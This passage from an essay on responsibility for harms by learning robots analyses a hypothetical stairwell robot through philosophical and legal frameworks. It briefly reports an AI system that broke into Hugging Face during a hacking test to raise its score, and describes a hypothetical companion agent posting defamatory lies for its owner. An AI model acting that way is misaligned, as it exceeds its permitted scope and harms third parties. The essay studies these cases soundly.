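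Matthias anticipated part of this objection. In a footnote he grants that a manufacturer may have statistical knowledge, for example that 97% of its elevators run within 1% of their best performance. But he argues that this knowledge does not rule out errors and so does not help answer the question of responsibility.

That seems too quick. Suppose the robot meets three strangers a week on the stairs and wrongly blocks one in a hundred. Over 14 months it meets about 180 of them. If the encounters are independent, the probability that it wrongly blocks at least one is:

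1 − 0.99¹⁸⁰ ≈ 0.84

Nobody can be sure how any single encounter will go, though the robot will almost certainly behave. But someone who knew these invented figures would have to expect a wrongful block sooner or later. We blame people for taking risks on the same basis, as when we blame someone for driving drunk even though drunk drivers usually get home without hitting anyone.

Whether anyone foresaw a harm depends on how broadly the harm is described. "The robot might hurt somebody" is true of every 30 kg machine, and if that counts as foresight, every owner is to blame for any harm their robot causes. But "The robot will block a resident's mother two weeks after an update" is so specific that nobody would foresee it. Criminal lawyers have the same problem with recklessness, which means knowingly disregarding a substantial risk. In *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, Danaher (2017)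 discusses the work of the legal scholar Neha Jain and reports disagreement over whether the person must have recognised the specific harm or only its general category. He adds that blaming commanders too easily could discourage useful machines as well as dangerous ones.

A sensible middle course is to describe the harm narrowly enough to suggest a precaution. For example, "The robot might stand in someone's way on the stairs and make them fall" suggests keeping it off the stairs or teaching it to step back. Someone who could have foreseen that risk and easily taken a precaution has a poor excuse for doing neither.

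It also helps to distinguish, as Porter does, between a robot's behaviour and the harm that results. Sometimes people foresee the behaviour but not the harm, as in her example of a missile that destroys a munitions factory as intended, after which the debris contaminates a village's only source of drinking water. In other cases they foresee neither. Porter imagines a care home whose lifting robots adapt their pressure and speed to each resident. One resident, Tom, expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a loud lawnmower runs outside, and the robot wrenches his shoulders and wrists. The stairwell case falls between the two. The buyers had seen the robot block a person on the stairs and praised it for doing so, but they may not have foreseen that it would also block people who were not thieves, and that one of them might fall.

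### The decision to use the robot

The people who decided to put a learning robot among others had plenty of time to think about it. Matthias allows for this in another footnote, where he says that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning elevators without properly advertising the dangers, though he separates this from responsibility for what a particular elevator does. The difference may matter little to the injured person. If the manufacturer knew that praise for one action also affects what the robot does in similar situations, and left this out of the manual, she can blame it for the omission even if no engineer could have predicted her fall.

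Porter bases her account on the decision to hand a task to an autonomous system. Whoever makes that decision has to answer for the results, she argues, even if they later lack the control and knowledge that blame normally requires. In the care home, this applies to the people who use the lifting robot and to those who designed and approved it. Having to answer for the results does not by itself make them blameworthy. They are to blame if they were negligent, if they left moral values out of their risk assessment, or if the purpose of using the robot did not justify the risk it imposed.

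Porter acknowledges that this standard is demanding. A careful care home could probably meet it, since the robots spare residents and staff a lot of strain. The buyers would find it harder, because catching the occasional parcel thief is a poor reason to let a heavy machine obstruct people on a staircase. They also in effect gave the robot that task, though they could reply that they bought it for household work and never asked it to catch thieves. The robot learns from approval, and they praised it when it happened to stop one.

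The claim that society cannot do without learning machines is also weaker for a housing cooperative than for Matthias's own examples, which include planetary exploration, traffic control and medical diagnosis. He suggests that there may be no safe alternative, but a cooperative has several, including a locked parcel box or a robot that does not learn at home. Figure's test of a fixed model in 30 unfamiliar homes suggests that some chores may not need local training, although the company reported the results itself.

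### The stairwell case, with and without the complaint

The first version of the case leaves out the courier. The robot blocks a thief, the buyers praise it, and for months it lets everyone else pass. Then the update arrives, and the mother falls. The buyers had control throughout, because they could have kept the robot in their flat. Whether they should have known is debatable. Telling a thief from a neighbour with a parcel is hard even for a person, and even a non-engineer could worry about a robot that tries. But the buyers had no sign that their praise had made the robot more likely to block other people, and perhaps no warning from the manufacturer that it could. I think most people would find them a little careless, but no worse than that. Matthias's second premise holds up fairly well in this version, at least for the buyers.

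If there was a complaint and it reached them, they had the same control over the robot as before, including the off switch, but they also knew that it stopped people who had every right to be on the staircase. They did not need to understand weights or features to know this. They still could not have predicted the day or the victim, but they could have foreseen this kind of harm, so they can no longer be excused on the ground that it was unforeseeable.

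The update does not make the harm unforeseeable. In the invented replay figures, the trained robot already blocked the visitor in 35 of 100 attempts under the old software, so the update made a known problem worse. That may reduce the buyers' share of the blame and add to the manufacturer's, but the courier had been stopped before the update.

A complaint changes the moral position only of the people it reaches and of those who should have made sure it reached them. If a resident told the cooperative's chairwoman and she forgot to pass it on, she knew about the problem, but the buyers are in the same position as if nobody had complained. So is the manufacturer, unless somebody contacted it.

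Suppose finally that the buyers did hear about the courier, laughed, and never thought about it again. *Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) describes two views of such ignorance. Michael Zimmerman holds that people are to blame for what they failed to realise only if the failure goes back to something they did while knowing it was wrong. If it never crossed the buyers' minds that they ought to act, he would have to excuse them. George Sher would still blame them, because he holds that people can be to blame without ever being aware of acting wrongly, provided that their ignorance comes from the beliefs, desires and dispositions that make them who they are. Sher's view fits this case better, because the three buyers showed something about themselves by finding it funny that their robot stops strangers, and the visitor can fairly resent that.

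### Responsibility without fault

In the version without a complaint, perhaps nobody deserves much blame for the woman's broken wrist. Several philosophers argue that someone can still be responsible for it.

Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, accept that there may be nobody to blame morally but argue that Matthias applies the control requirement too broadly. Societies have long held parents, pet owners and employers responsible for damage they did not directly control. Producers are liable for some harms because they profit from the activity. For learning robots, Marino and Tamburrini would likewise ask which damage society can tolerate and who should compensate for it, instead of who is to blame. How well the rules for animals, children and employees fit a robot is a separate legal question.

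Goetze thinks that compensation rules of this sort solve the wrong problem. Strict liability determines who pays and, by design, leaves open how we should regard that person. Someone who did everything right and someone who ignored a warning might each pay the same medical bill, but the visitor would have good reason to treat them differently.

Another proposal is that somebody should accept the blame in advance. *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2013) calls this "blank check" responsibility. Before an army deploys autonomous robots, a person of sufficiently high rank, who understands that the robots make their own decisions, freely agrees to take the blame or praise for whatever they do. Ship's captains already accept similar responsibility for their officers. If nobody agrees, the army should not deploy the robots.

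Champagne and Tonkens argue that people can take on blame for harm they did not cause, and that free and informed consent makes this fair. I doubt that this produces blame in the ordinary sense, since a woman who volunteers to serve her brother's prison sentence does not become guilty of his crime. But the idea is useful as a condition for letting a robot into a shared space. The cooperative could ask the buyers to accept responsibility in writing before the robot first used the stairs, and any hesitation might reveal doubts about its safety. The weak point is whether their consent would be informed. A general can demand tests and briefings before signing, whereas three residents might sign for a machine whose learning they cannot inspect.

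Goetze instead starts from relationships people already have. If a child pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at dinner, we expect the parents to apologise, check for burns and help clean up. We would think it odd if they only scolded the child, as a guest at another table might. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We do not blame the driver, but something would be wrong with him if he shrugged it off. Goetze calls this relation moral entanglement. It arises where it is unclear how far a person's own agency is involved in what someone or something else did, and it gives the person reasons to apologise, explain and make amends even though they are not at fault.

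The proposal is aimed at computing professionals, but it seems to fit trainers at least as well. The buyers spent 14 months shaping the robot, and its behaviour can't be cleanly separated from their choices. Whether or not they should have foreseen the harm, they owe it to the visitor to go and see her, explain honestly how they trained the robot, and give her some help while her wrist heals.

However, for Goetze the reasons grow stronger the more central the relationship is to a person's identity, which is why parents owe more than fellow citizens do. A buyer who thinks of the robot almost as a son would then owe more than one who treats it as an appliance, even if both had praised it equally often. That looks backwards, because how much a person has shaped the robot seems a better measure of what they owe than how much they care about it.

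### Whether a gap exists, and whether it matters

Some writers deny that there is a responsibility gap to fill. Champagne lists Daniel Tigard among them. Tigard argues, roughly, that responsibility takes several forms and that our practices are flexible enough to find one that applies. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a 2026 chapter on military AI, reaches a similar conclusion, attributing any accountability gap to deliberate or negligent choices by organisations, not to the technology. That describes the courier incident well, because the cooperative had let a robot onto its stairs without deciding who would deal with complaints about it.

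Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may occur but sees little reason to worry about them, a position Champagne sets out in order to attack. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives two arguments that support Königs's view. The first is that if blame is meant to prevent a repetition, a programmer can often do that by fixing the machine. The second is that if blame is meant to affirm the victim's worth, a community can do that in other ways, as it does at a funeral.

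Champagne replies that an unproblematic responsibility gap is a contradiction, like a calamity that bothers nobody. This is a point about the meaning of the term and shows little about the size of the problem. By the end of his discussion, he claims only that a gap must be problematic to some degree. He argues more convincingly that if nobody expects to answer for harm, fewer people will try to prevent it, and that a programmer can only fix a fault that somebody reports.

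In 2021 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci proposed that there are four responsibility gaps. A culpability gap arises when nobody deserves the blame, and a moral accountability gap when people cannot explain to each other what they did and why. A public accountability gap arises when citizens cannot get an explanation from officials, and an active responsibility gap when people do not recognise or take up their duty to prevent harm. The stairwell case has little to do with officials, and once the complaint is included, there are plenty of people to blame. But a debate only about blame would miss that the buyers may be unable to explain why the robot chose that visitor, and that for weeks nobody thought it was their job to do anything about the courier.

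John Danaher's earlier article looked for ways to close the gap, but in 2022 he argued that some gaps may be welcome when people face tragic choices. In these choices, every option wrongs somebody and the person who chooses carries a heavy burden. Letting a machine decide could spare people some of that burden. If two residents have fallen, for example, a care home might prefer its robot to decide which one gets help first. But organisations may start to describe ordinary negligence as tragedy. There was no tragic choice on the stairs, since the robot could have let the woman pass.

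### Three trainers and a company of thousands

The "problem of many hands" arises when so many people contribute to a harm that nobody can say who is responsible for what. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* illustrates it with the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, somebody else had failed to check them, and the designers had provided no warning light. Several people were to blame, so there was no gap in Matthias's sense, but it was hard to find out how much each was to blame.

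A robot manufacturer has the same problem. One team picks the training data, another decides how widely praise should spread, a third tests the update, and a manager approves it. Goetze argues that this dilutes causal responsibility so much that it is hard to justify attributing the harm to any one of them.

With three trainers the search is much shorter. Everyone knows who they are, and they can probably remember who praised what. Even so, a small version of the problem survives. In the earlier worked example, each buyer praised the robot once for blocking the thief, and the estimate *Q* for blocking other people rose each time:

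| Praises for blocking the thief | *Q* for blocking the courier | *Q* for blocking the mother |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.39 |

The robot stopped the courier because his figure was above the old threshold of 0.5, which took praise from all three buyers. After the update lowered the threshold to 0.3, praise from any two was enough for the robot to block the mother. So each buyer can truthfully say that the robot would have blocked the mother without their praise. If that excused one buyer, it would excuse all three, even though the figure would have stayed at 0 if none of them had praised the robot. A better question is whether each buyer helped teach the robot to stop people, and all three did.

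Responsibility is clearer in a small team, but the team has less expertise and less access to the system. The buyers cannot inspect the model, look up which features their praise has strengthened, or run a scene a hundred times before letting the robot out. They can withhold praise, say no, and shut the door, but this gives them only imprecise control, and they may not know that approving of one act makes a different one more likely. Goetze argues that computing professionals should take responsibility partly because they are best placed to anticipate harm and correct the system, but that reason does not apply to people who bought the robot for help with the laundry.

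The manufacturer's staff have the tools and the training, but they don't know the staircase. An engineer could have said at once that a robot praised for blocking a thief might also block couriers, but had no way of knowing that anyone in this building had given such praise. The buyers knew about the praise, and about the courier if the complaint reached them, but they didn't know how the two were connected. One call to the manufacturer's support line would have given both pieces of information to someone able to use them.

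## What the trainers are responsible for

The three buyers spent 14 months teaching their robot. Paragraph 56 of the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution of 16 February 2017, proposes that "the longer a robot's training, the greater the responsibility of its trainer should be". It also says that anyone looking for the person behind a robot's harmful behaviour should not confuse skills that come from training with skills that depend strictly on the robot's own ability to learn.

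The resolution was not binding. Parliament was asking the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to propose legislation, so paragraph 56 created no duties, and trainers' legal liability depends on other rules. Both parts of the paragraph sound reasonable as moral claims, but the stairs case raises problems for each.

### Long training and careful training

A new robot behaves as its manufacturer built it to. After a year of lessons, more of its behavior comes from the household that taught it, so it seems fair to hold the household more responsible.

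But the length of the training shows how much influence the trainers had, and very little about how well they used it. In the earlier worked example, three praises for blocking the thief left the robot's estimate *Q* for blocking the mother at 0.39, above the updated threshold of 0.3. Suppose each buyer had also told the robot off once for blocking a courier. The estimate for the mother would have fallen to 0.27, then 0.19, then 0.13. After the update, *Q* would be 0.40 for blocking the thief and 0.20 for blocking the courier, so the robot would still stop the thief and let everyone else pass. This second household would have given twice as many lessons as the first. If only length counted, it would bear more responsibility, even though its robot would be safer.

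Time also matters because people who live with a robot for 14 months have many chances to see how it treats others, which makes it harder for them to claim they could not have known. A buyer who taught the robot for only a weekend before the courier incident has a better excuse.

Under the paragraph, the trainer's responsibility also depends on the robot's autonomy and capacity to learn. A robot that learns easily picks up more from its trainer, but also more from the children on the stairs, and the trainer has less control over a more autonomous robot. Elsewhere in the same resolution, the European Parliament notes that the more autonomous robots are, the less they are simple tools in the hands of an owner or user. The two passages are consistent only if the trainer's responsibility starts with the decision to teach such a machine among other people. Someone who takes on a robot that picks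 up habits from everybody has to watch it more closely.

### Taught and self-learned skills

Some teaching methods make it easy to tell what the trainer taught. A buyer who guides the robot's arm to the cutlery drawer has taught it where the forks go. But a robot can also learn on its own by trial and error, as the robot dog Matthias imagined does when it finds that galloping saves battery power.

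Praise blurs this distinction because the robot acts first and the person only reacts. In Chiang's (2010) science-fiction novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, for example, the company Blue Gamma sells "digients", digital creatures that live in a virtual world and know almost nothing until their owners teach them. One owner's digient, Natasha, hugs another that has fallen and is crying, and the owner praises her lavishly. Natasha then pushes over a third digient to make him cry, hugs him, and looks round for more praise.

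Natasha's owner taught her to hug and praised her for it, and Natasha worked out the push herself to earn that praise. It would be harsh to blame the owner for the first push. But if the owner kept praising the hugs after seeing how Natasha got them, the owner would be to blame for the next push.

The trainers' responsibility depends partly on what they did once they had seen the behaviour. If they notice a habit the robot learned by itself, could correct it and don't, they become responsible for it much as if they had taught it. The robot may have blocked the thief entirely by itself, but the buyers became responsible for that habit when they praised it. It also blocked the courier by itself, and they became responsible for that habit when they received the complaint and let it continue.

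Stanford HAI's *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud, Who Is to Blame?* (2021) describes a hypothetical artificial companion that has adapted to its owner over years of living with her, without any deliberate teaching. One evening it overhears her complaining about a colleague. Acting as her ally, it logs on to Twitter for her and posts vicious lies that do lasting damage to the colleague's reputation. The colleague might hold the owner responsible, since she had authorised the agent to tweet, and the owner might blame the manufacturer. The article concludes that the attack almost certainly resulted from both the agent's design and its experience, though it may be impossible to work out how much each contributed.

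The owner was entitled to complain at home about a colleague, and she was not training the agent just because it overheard her. She also let the agent post in her name without checking each message. She made that decision as its keeper, so she is responsible for it even if she taught the agent nothing. The thought experiment leaves open how she had reacted before when the agent took her side. If she used to laugh when it mocked people she disliked, she had reason to expect it to do so again. If she never encouraged it, most of the blame belongs to whoever designed an agent that treats a complaint as a reason to act.

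An owner can counsel her agent to behave better, but, as Stanford HAI cautions, this may not work. She can also withdraw its permission to post. Trainers who cannot be sure what a robot has learned can usually still limit where it goes and what it may do.

### Breeder, trainer and user

Guide dogs show how responsibility divides when some people shape an animal and others live with it. Sullins, in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, uses them to challenge the simple picture in which a user who harms a victim with a tool takes the blame. He observes that when a dog guides a blind person well, we praise both the trainer's skill and the dog. Balogh (2019), in *Probing Networked Agency*, adds the breeder and the person who developed the training programme to this group. Whether the dog, or a robot in its place, deserves any share of the responsibility is a separate question.

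If a guide dog leads its user into traffic, the breeder, the trainer and the user are each responsible for the stage they controlled and for the warning signs they could see at that stage. The breeder may be at fault if every dog from the same litter panics at lorries, and the trainer may be at fault if the training school never practised on busy roads. The user is partly at fault if he has let the dog chase pigeons for months and ignored two near misses.

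The stairwell robot's manufacturer is like a guide dog's breeder, but the buyers both train and use the robot, and they are amateurs. A guide-dog school trains a dog and tests it before handing it over, whereas the robot's buyers never finish training it and nobody tests the result.

Balogh also points out that breeders and trainers have to work with a temperament that existed before they intervened, while people engineer a robot's nature from the start. She concludes that responsibility for a robot's behaviour should always fall on the human innovator, the user or both. In support, she quotes Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, who argue that humans completely understand a robot's circuitry and wrote its instructions. This overstates how much anyone knows about a learning robot, because an engineer can understand every circuit and still not know how one household's praise has changed its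 parameters. But the comparison does suggest that a robot's manufacturer has more to answer for than a breeder, because the manufacturer can choose how its robots learn from praise and a breeder has no such choice with dogs.

### Hilbert's five layers

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, proposes a general way to divide responsibility for AI among the people who shape it. The article, published in PNAS in October, deals mainly with chatbots, social media and the American courts. Hilbert starts from the fact that every machine-learning system needs an objective function, a measure it is trained to raise or lower, and that a person has to choose it. Other people then make choices about data, settings and use. Hilbert thinks responsibility should follow these intentions, which he groups into five layers, numbered 0 to 4, each with a counterpart in bringing up a child.

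| Layer | Who acts, according to Hilbert | Counterpart in raising a child | In the stairwell case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective function | Investor, AI developer | Parents' basic choices of language, values and culture | The manufacturer decides that approval counts as reward |
| 1. Training and alignment | AI developer | Upbringing and schooling, with rewards and corrections | The manufacturer trains the base model and the update; the buyers praise the robot for 14 months |
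| 2. Deployment | Provider, deployer | The rules of a school or club | The manufacturer sets limits and writes warnings; the buyers let the robot use the stairs, and the cooperative allows it |
| 3. User interaction | End user | Instructions from a teacher, coach or friend | Anyone gives the robot an order or reacts to it on a particular day |
| 4. Duty of care | End user, operator | Firm correction when something starts to go wrong | The buyers and the cooperative deal with complaints; the manufacturer watches for trouble after the update |

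The last column applies Hilbert's framework to a case he does not discuss. The framework has no layer for the visiting mother, while the buyers belong in several. They are end users, which puts them in layers 3 and 4. But Hilbert reserves layer 3 for specific instructions and describes layer 1 as the stage at which rewards and corrections form a system's lasting dispositions, as the buyers' praise did. He assumes that a developer finishes training a system before customers use it, but local training moves part of layer 1 into the home. The buyers are also keepers, so they make layer 2 decisions too.

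Within a layer, responsibility depends on how specific a person's intention was and on what they knew or should have known. Hilbert borrows the scale of American criminal law, which runs from purpose through knowledge and recklessness down to negligence, and he explains it with dice. Someone who makes a die with a single face knows how it will land. The maker of a fair six-sided die has chosen the range of outcomes but no particular throw. If the same number coming up five times in a row would cause damage, a clear warning might be enough to shift responsibility from the maker to the person who throws it. (Hilbert puts the chance at 0.01%. That is about right for one particular number, but the chance for any number is nearer 0.08%.)

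The buyers were making some of the robot's behaviors more likely without having been told what those behaviors could be. If the manual had warned them that praising the robot for stopping one person makes it more likely to stop others, much of the responsibility would have passed to them. Without that warning, more of it stayed with the manufacturer, at least until the courier complained.

Hilbert then puts the same three questions to each party.

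*Attribution* concerns whether the party acted intentionally, and under what description. When the buyers said "well done", they meant to reward the robot for stopping a thief, but they also unintentionally taught it to obstruct visitors.

*Causation* depends on whether the party's choices led to the harm and whether a harm of that kind was foreseeable. If the behaviour emerged without anyone designing it, Hilbert also asks whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. In the invented replay, many of the blocks needed both the household's training and the update, so both the buyers and the manufacturer helped cause the harm. Whether the buyers could have foreseen the harm depends mostly on the complaint. The manufacturer had an obvious alternative design, a robot that praise could never teach to stand in someone's way.

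*Apportionment* is the question of how large each party's share should be, in proportion to the first two answers. When several people's contributions cannot be separated, Hilbert accepts joint and several liability, under which the injured person can recover the full amount from any one of them. He adds that shares come from a rule and that nobody can determine them as precise probabilities. The training and the update are inseparable contributions to the blocks that arose only when the two were combined.

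If the complaint reached the buyers, the answers to all three questions count against them. If it never reached them, the case against them on the first two questions is much weaker, and the manufacturer's choice to let the robot learn obstruction from praise matters more.

Hilbert discloses that he has given expert testimony in ongoing lawsuits over social media algorithms and AI. That doesn't make him wrong, but his framework suits the people who bring such cases because it assumes that someone's intention always lies behind the harm.

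### A chain that never breaks

Hilbert argues that the chain of human intention behind an AI system's output can weaken but never breaks. In his view, it would break only if a system could rewrite its own objective function, keeping nothing that people had given it, and he says no existing system can do this.

This is probably true, but tracing the robot's behaviour on the stairs to a human choice shows only that the choice was one of the causes. It does not show that the person who made it could have foreseen a broken wrist, which is what Matthias's argument was about. The behaviour can be traced to the buyers' praise and the manufacturer's design, but also to the cooperative's decision to admit these three buyers as members and the architect's decision to give the building stairs.

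Hilbert accepts part of this. He writes that unforeseeability weakens responsibility even when the chain from praise to accident is unbroken, and he looks for a foreseeable category of harm rather than a specific harm that somebody intended. But then responsibility depends mostly on foreseeability. Two households could have equally unbroken chains, and only the one that ignored a warning might deserve blame.

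He also thinks that people bear more responsibility for choosing a goal when a system behaves unexpectedly in pursuing it. One of his examples is from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its software's hacking abilities with the safety classifiers switched off, and the software broke into the AI company Hugging Face to try to score better. The harm was close to the task, since a program told to hack may well hack the wrong target. A family that praises a robot for fetching umbrellas does not become more responsible in the same way when it later finds the robot taking them from the neighbours, unless the family saw the first theft.

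The claim is also hard to apply to lessons nobody meant to give. Hilbert describes each layer as the deliberate act of an identifiable person. But when residents step aside on the stairs and the robot learns to walk straight at people, the residents only mean to get out of the way. The deliberate act was the engineers' decision to reward the robot for reaching the landing quickly. That is a good reason to hold the manufacturer responsible for accidental lessons, but not a reason to blame the residents.

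### Parents and neighbours

Hilbert's comparison with children leaves open who the parents are, and other writers disagree about it. In *Raising AI*, De Kai (2025) says that everybody is a parent. He is writing about the AI behind social media, search and chatbots, which imitates and amplifies what people do, so he asks each of us to act as "parental guardians and role models" for it and to remember that we are its training data.

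A reviewer objected in 2026 that this treats the wrong people as parents. Children also copy their siblings, classmates and neighbours, without those people becoming their parents. Parents accept responsibility for a child, control its early surroundings and help form its values before it goes out into the world. The reviewer argued that the engineers who train an AI system do these things, as do the companies that later deploy it. Users are part of the community around the system, with some influence but without a parent's responsibility.

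Researchers in the field have been slow to accept the role of caregiver. Croeser and Eckersley (2019) observe in *Theories of Parenting and Their Application to Artificial Intelligence* that engineers who build childlike robots write about "the caregiver" without placing themselves in that role.

For the systems De Kai has in mind, the reviewer is right. Hilbert puts ChatGPT's audience at 900 million people a week, and a single user's good manners will hardly change how it treats anyone else. The stairwell robot, however, has three trainers, who supply most of its feedback, decide where it goes, and can switch it off. That gives them much of a guardian's control, even though the manufacturer formed the robot's basic dispositions before they met it and still decides how it learns. Their responsibility should match their control, and it would shrink if they rarely saw the robot or if an update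 could override what they taught it.

The other 37 residents are more like the reviewer's community. They are bystanders and have no duty to train the robot, and neither they nor their children are to blame if it picks up bad habits from their ordinary behaviour.

A bystander shares the blame for teaching the robot mischief if she does it on purpose, knows or should know that the robot learns from her, and could have expected that kind of harm. A teenager who claps every time the robot startles someone, so that it will do it again, meets all three conditions if a startled neighbour falls. If he keeps it up for weeks, he has become a trainer. A guest who cheers once, without knowing that the robot learns from cheering, does not meet the conditions.

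The teenager's share of the blame need not reduce anyone else's, because blame is not a fixed amount. If the buyers watched him and found it funny, his role does not make them less to blame. When judging a user's conduct, Hilbert also asks whether the user got around reasonable safeguards. If a robot accepts lessons from anyone, as the chatbot Tay did, it has no such safeguards, and its manufacturer should have expected somebody to teach it bad behavior.

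### What a trainer owes the community

These arguments support five duties, which apply whether or not anyone has been hurt.

Trainers' first responsibility is to know the robot's limits. A model "licence for users" attached to the European Parliament's resolution includes a reminder that any robot may be limited in what it can perceive, understand and do. A trainer also needs to know how the robot learns: which reactions count as praise, whether strangers can teach it, and whether a lesson about one person affects how it treats others. In Chiang's novella, a customer complains that his digient ignores commands that other people's digients obey. An employee explains that the digient can't read his face because his avatar in the virtual world is a shower of gold coins. The customer refuses to change it because he paid good money for it. He is at fault for the poor training only after the explanation,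 because until then he had made an honest mistake.

Trainers can find out some of this for themselves. After each update, somebody the robot has never met could walk past it on the stairs while a buyer stands beside it, ready to switch it off. The updated robot in the replay blocked the visitor 71 times in 100, so three such walks would have had about a 98% chance of exposing the problem:

1 − 0.29³ ≈ 0.98

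Rare faults are much harder to catch with a few test walks. A robot that blocks one stranger in a hundred would pass ten strangers without blocking any of them about 90% of the time. If the manufacturer cannot say how widely a lesson affects the robot's behavior, a few tests without a mistake do not justify leaving it alone with people who never agreed to meet it.

Trainers should also consider everyone who shares the space. Teaching a robot where the cups go affects only the household, but teaching it whom to stop on the stairs affects 37 other residents and their visitors. Before rewarding the robot for stopping people, the buyers should have asked whether those who might be mistaken for a thief would accept it, and raised the matter at a cooperative meeting. The buyers may not be the best judges of what the robot should learn. Croeser and Eckersley advise developers that training data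 from places they don't understand may contain things they would not want a child to learn without guidance. The same is true of a household's habits, which its members seldom notice.

When somebody complains, the trainers should take the robot off the stairs that day and find out what happened before letting it back. They also need to correct it and tell the manufacturer, who may have had similar reports from other buildings. The complaint does not have to be proved first. If it turns out to be wrong, the buyers have lost a few days of help, which is much less serious than a broken wrist. Hilbert cites a 2014 American cyberbullying case for the idea that parents must keep supervising a child once they know the child is harming others online, and he applies the idea to companies that run AI systems. It applies at least as well to three people who can keep their robot off the stairs by shutting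 a door.

A record of what the trainers taught would make all of this easier. In Chiang's story, days before Blue Gamma's launch, a digient shaped like a lion cub bumps into a bridge and swears. The staff search the sound archive of every training session and trace the word to a trainer in the Australian office, who seems to have banged his knee three days earlier. He had also sworn, less loudly, in the weeks before, but there is no time to repeat weeks of training. The company restores all the digients to three-day-old copies, erasing everything else they have learned since then, including how to roll down a hill, and hopes the earlier swearing had no effect.

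Few households will keep an archive like that, and the neighbours might object if they did. The European Parliament proposed that advanced robots carry a "black box" recording what they do and the logic that contributed to their decisions. Such a log might show that the robot registered approval at 6.40 one evening, but not that the buyers were cheering because the man on the stairs was a thief. A dated line in a notebook would record that reason and help an investigator, or the buyers themselves, decide which lesson to undo. Undoing it also requires the household to behave differently afterwards. Another owner in Chiang's story twice restores her misbehaving digient from an earlier copy, and both times it misbehaves again.

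The last duty arises when a trainer leaves. Strange Horizons describes the novella as covering about a decade, in which the digients' popularity rises and falls and only a few people go on raising them. Kara.Reviews' *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* recounts that the company goes out of business and that two of its former employees are among those who keep their digients running. Real trainers will also move house, fall out with each other or lose interest. A buyer who leaves should tell the others what she taught the robot, pass on her notes and any complaints, and make sure it no longer takes lessons from her. A new owner needs the same information and the option to wipe the local training and start again.

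Trainers need to take some care even when they only pause a robot. In Chiang's story, a digient who has been switched off for a month wakes believing that last month's outing was yesterday, and argues with his friends until three of them contradict him. Similarly, a robot switched off all winter might treat a neighbour who moved in at Christmas as an intruder.

A trainer who leaves is still responsible for what she kept to herself. If she tells the other two about the courier and they ignore it, they are mainly at fault for the next blocked visitor. But she is mainly at fault if she says nothing and they have no other way of knowing, even if she now lives in another city.

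## Legal liability of owners and trainers: animals, children and employees compared

To get her hospital bills paid, the visiting mother needs to find somebody who is legally liable, and blaming the trainers does not make them liable. A claim against the manufacturer would mostly fall under product liability, which has its own rules. If she sued the people in the building, she would normally have to show that they were negligent.

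Lawmakers have been deciding for nearly 4,000 years who pays when an ox, a child or a servant causes damage, and several writers want to extend one of these rules to robots.

### Negligence by a trainer

In an English negligence case, the injured person has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that he breached it, that the breach caused her injury, and that she suffered damage that courts compensate. Other common-law countries use much the same test. In the English version of LawEuro's *German Civil Code (BGB)*, section 823 likewise requires a person who negligently and unlawfully injures somebody's body or health to compensate them.

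*Duty* is easy to establish. People must take care not to injure anyone their actions could foreseeably hurt, which clearly includes visitors on a shared staircase. This duty doesn't depend on who owns the robot, so a buyer who taught it to stop people, sold her share and moved away could still be liable for what she taught it.

*Breach* means taking less care than a reasonable person would have taken. Inexperience is a poor excuse. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), English judges held a learner driver to the standard of a competent driver after she hit a lamp post, breaking her instructor's kneecap. Robot trainers have no equivalent of the driving test and no established practice to compare them with, so a court would have to rely on the robot's manual and common sense.

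The American judge Learned Hand put the reasoning into a formula in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden *B* is smaller than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose the robot meets 156 strangers a year on the stairs, one in twenty of the people it blocks falls, and a fall costs $10,000 on average. Keeping the robot in the flat would cost the buyers $200 a year in lost convenience. Before any complaint, they might reasonably have believed that it wrongly blocks one stranger in a thousand. The expected loss is then 156 × 0.001 × 0.05 × $10,000 = $78 a year, which is less than $200, so they were not negligent. Once they hear about the courier, that estimate is hard to defend. If the robot wrongly blocks one stranger in a hundred, the expected loss is $780 a year, and they should have kept it in the flat. These figures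 are invented, and English judges weigh these factors without a formula, but one complaint can turn reasonable conduct into a breach even if the robot has not changed.

*Causation* requires evidence that the injury would probably not have happened without the breach, which in England means a probability above 50%. In the invented replay, a timely "no" over the courier might have cut the number of blocks from 71 to 10, a reduction of about 86%, which is easily enough. It is harder to show that any one buyer's praise for stopping the thief made the difference, because each can say that the other two's praise was enough. Her lawyer would have a stronger argument that the buyers left the robot on the stairs, since any of the three could have shut the door. Under section 830 of the German Civil Code, if several people were involved and nobody can establish whose act caused the damage, each of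 them is responsible.

*Damage* is obvious from the X-ray. A court can reduce the award if the injured person was also careless, but stepping back from a 30 kg machine hardly counts as carelessness.

The cooperative may also be liable. In England, whoever controls a shared staircase must take reasonable care to keep lawful visitors safe. If the chairwoman received the complaint but never passed it on to the buyers, they might have a defence, and the cooperative would be at serious risk of liability.

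### Animals

In Science Friday's radio programme *Why Oxen Were The Original Robots* (2021), Kate Darling, a robotics researcher then at the MIT Media Lab, pointed out that some of the earliest known laws deal with an ox that unexpectedly gores somebody in the street. Under the Code of Hammurabi, issued in Babylon around 1750 BC, the family of a man killed this way had no claim. But if the local authorities had warned the owner that his ox gored people, and he failed to control it, he owed half a mina of silver for the death of a free man. An owner who had been warned was in much the same position as the buyers after the courier complaint.

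Common-law judges later distinguished between wild and tame animals. The keeper of a tiger had to pay for any injury it caused, but the keeper of a dog had to pay only if he knew that the dog was dangerous. American lawyers call the rule for dogs the "one free bite" rule, although Cofone (2018), in *Servers and Waiters*, notes that statutes in many states now make owners pay for the first bite as well.

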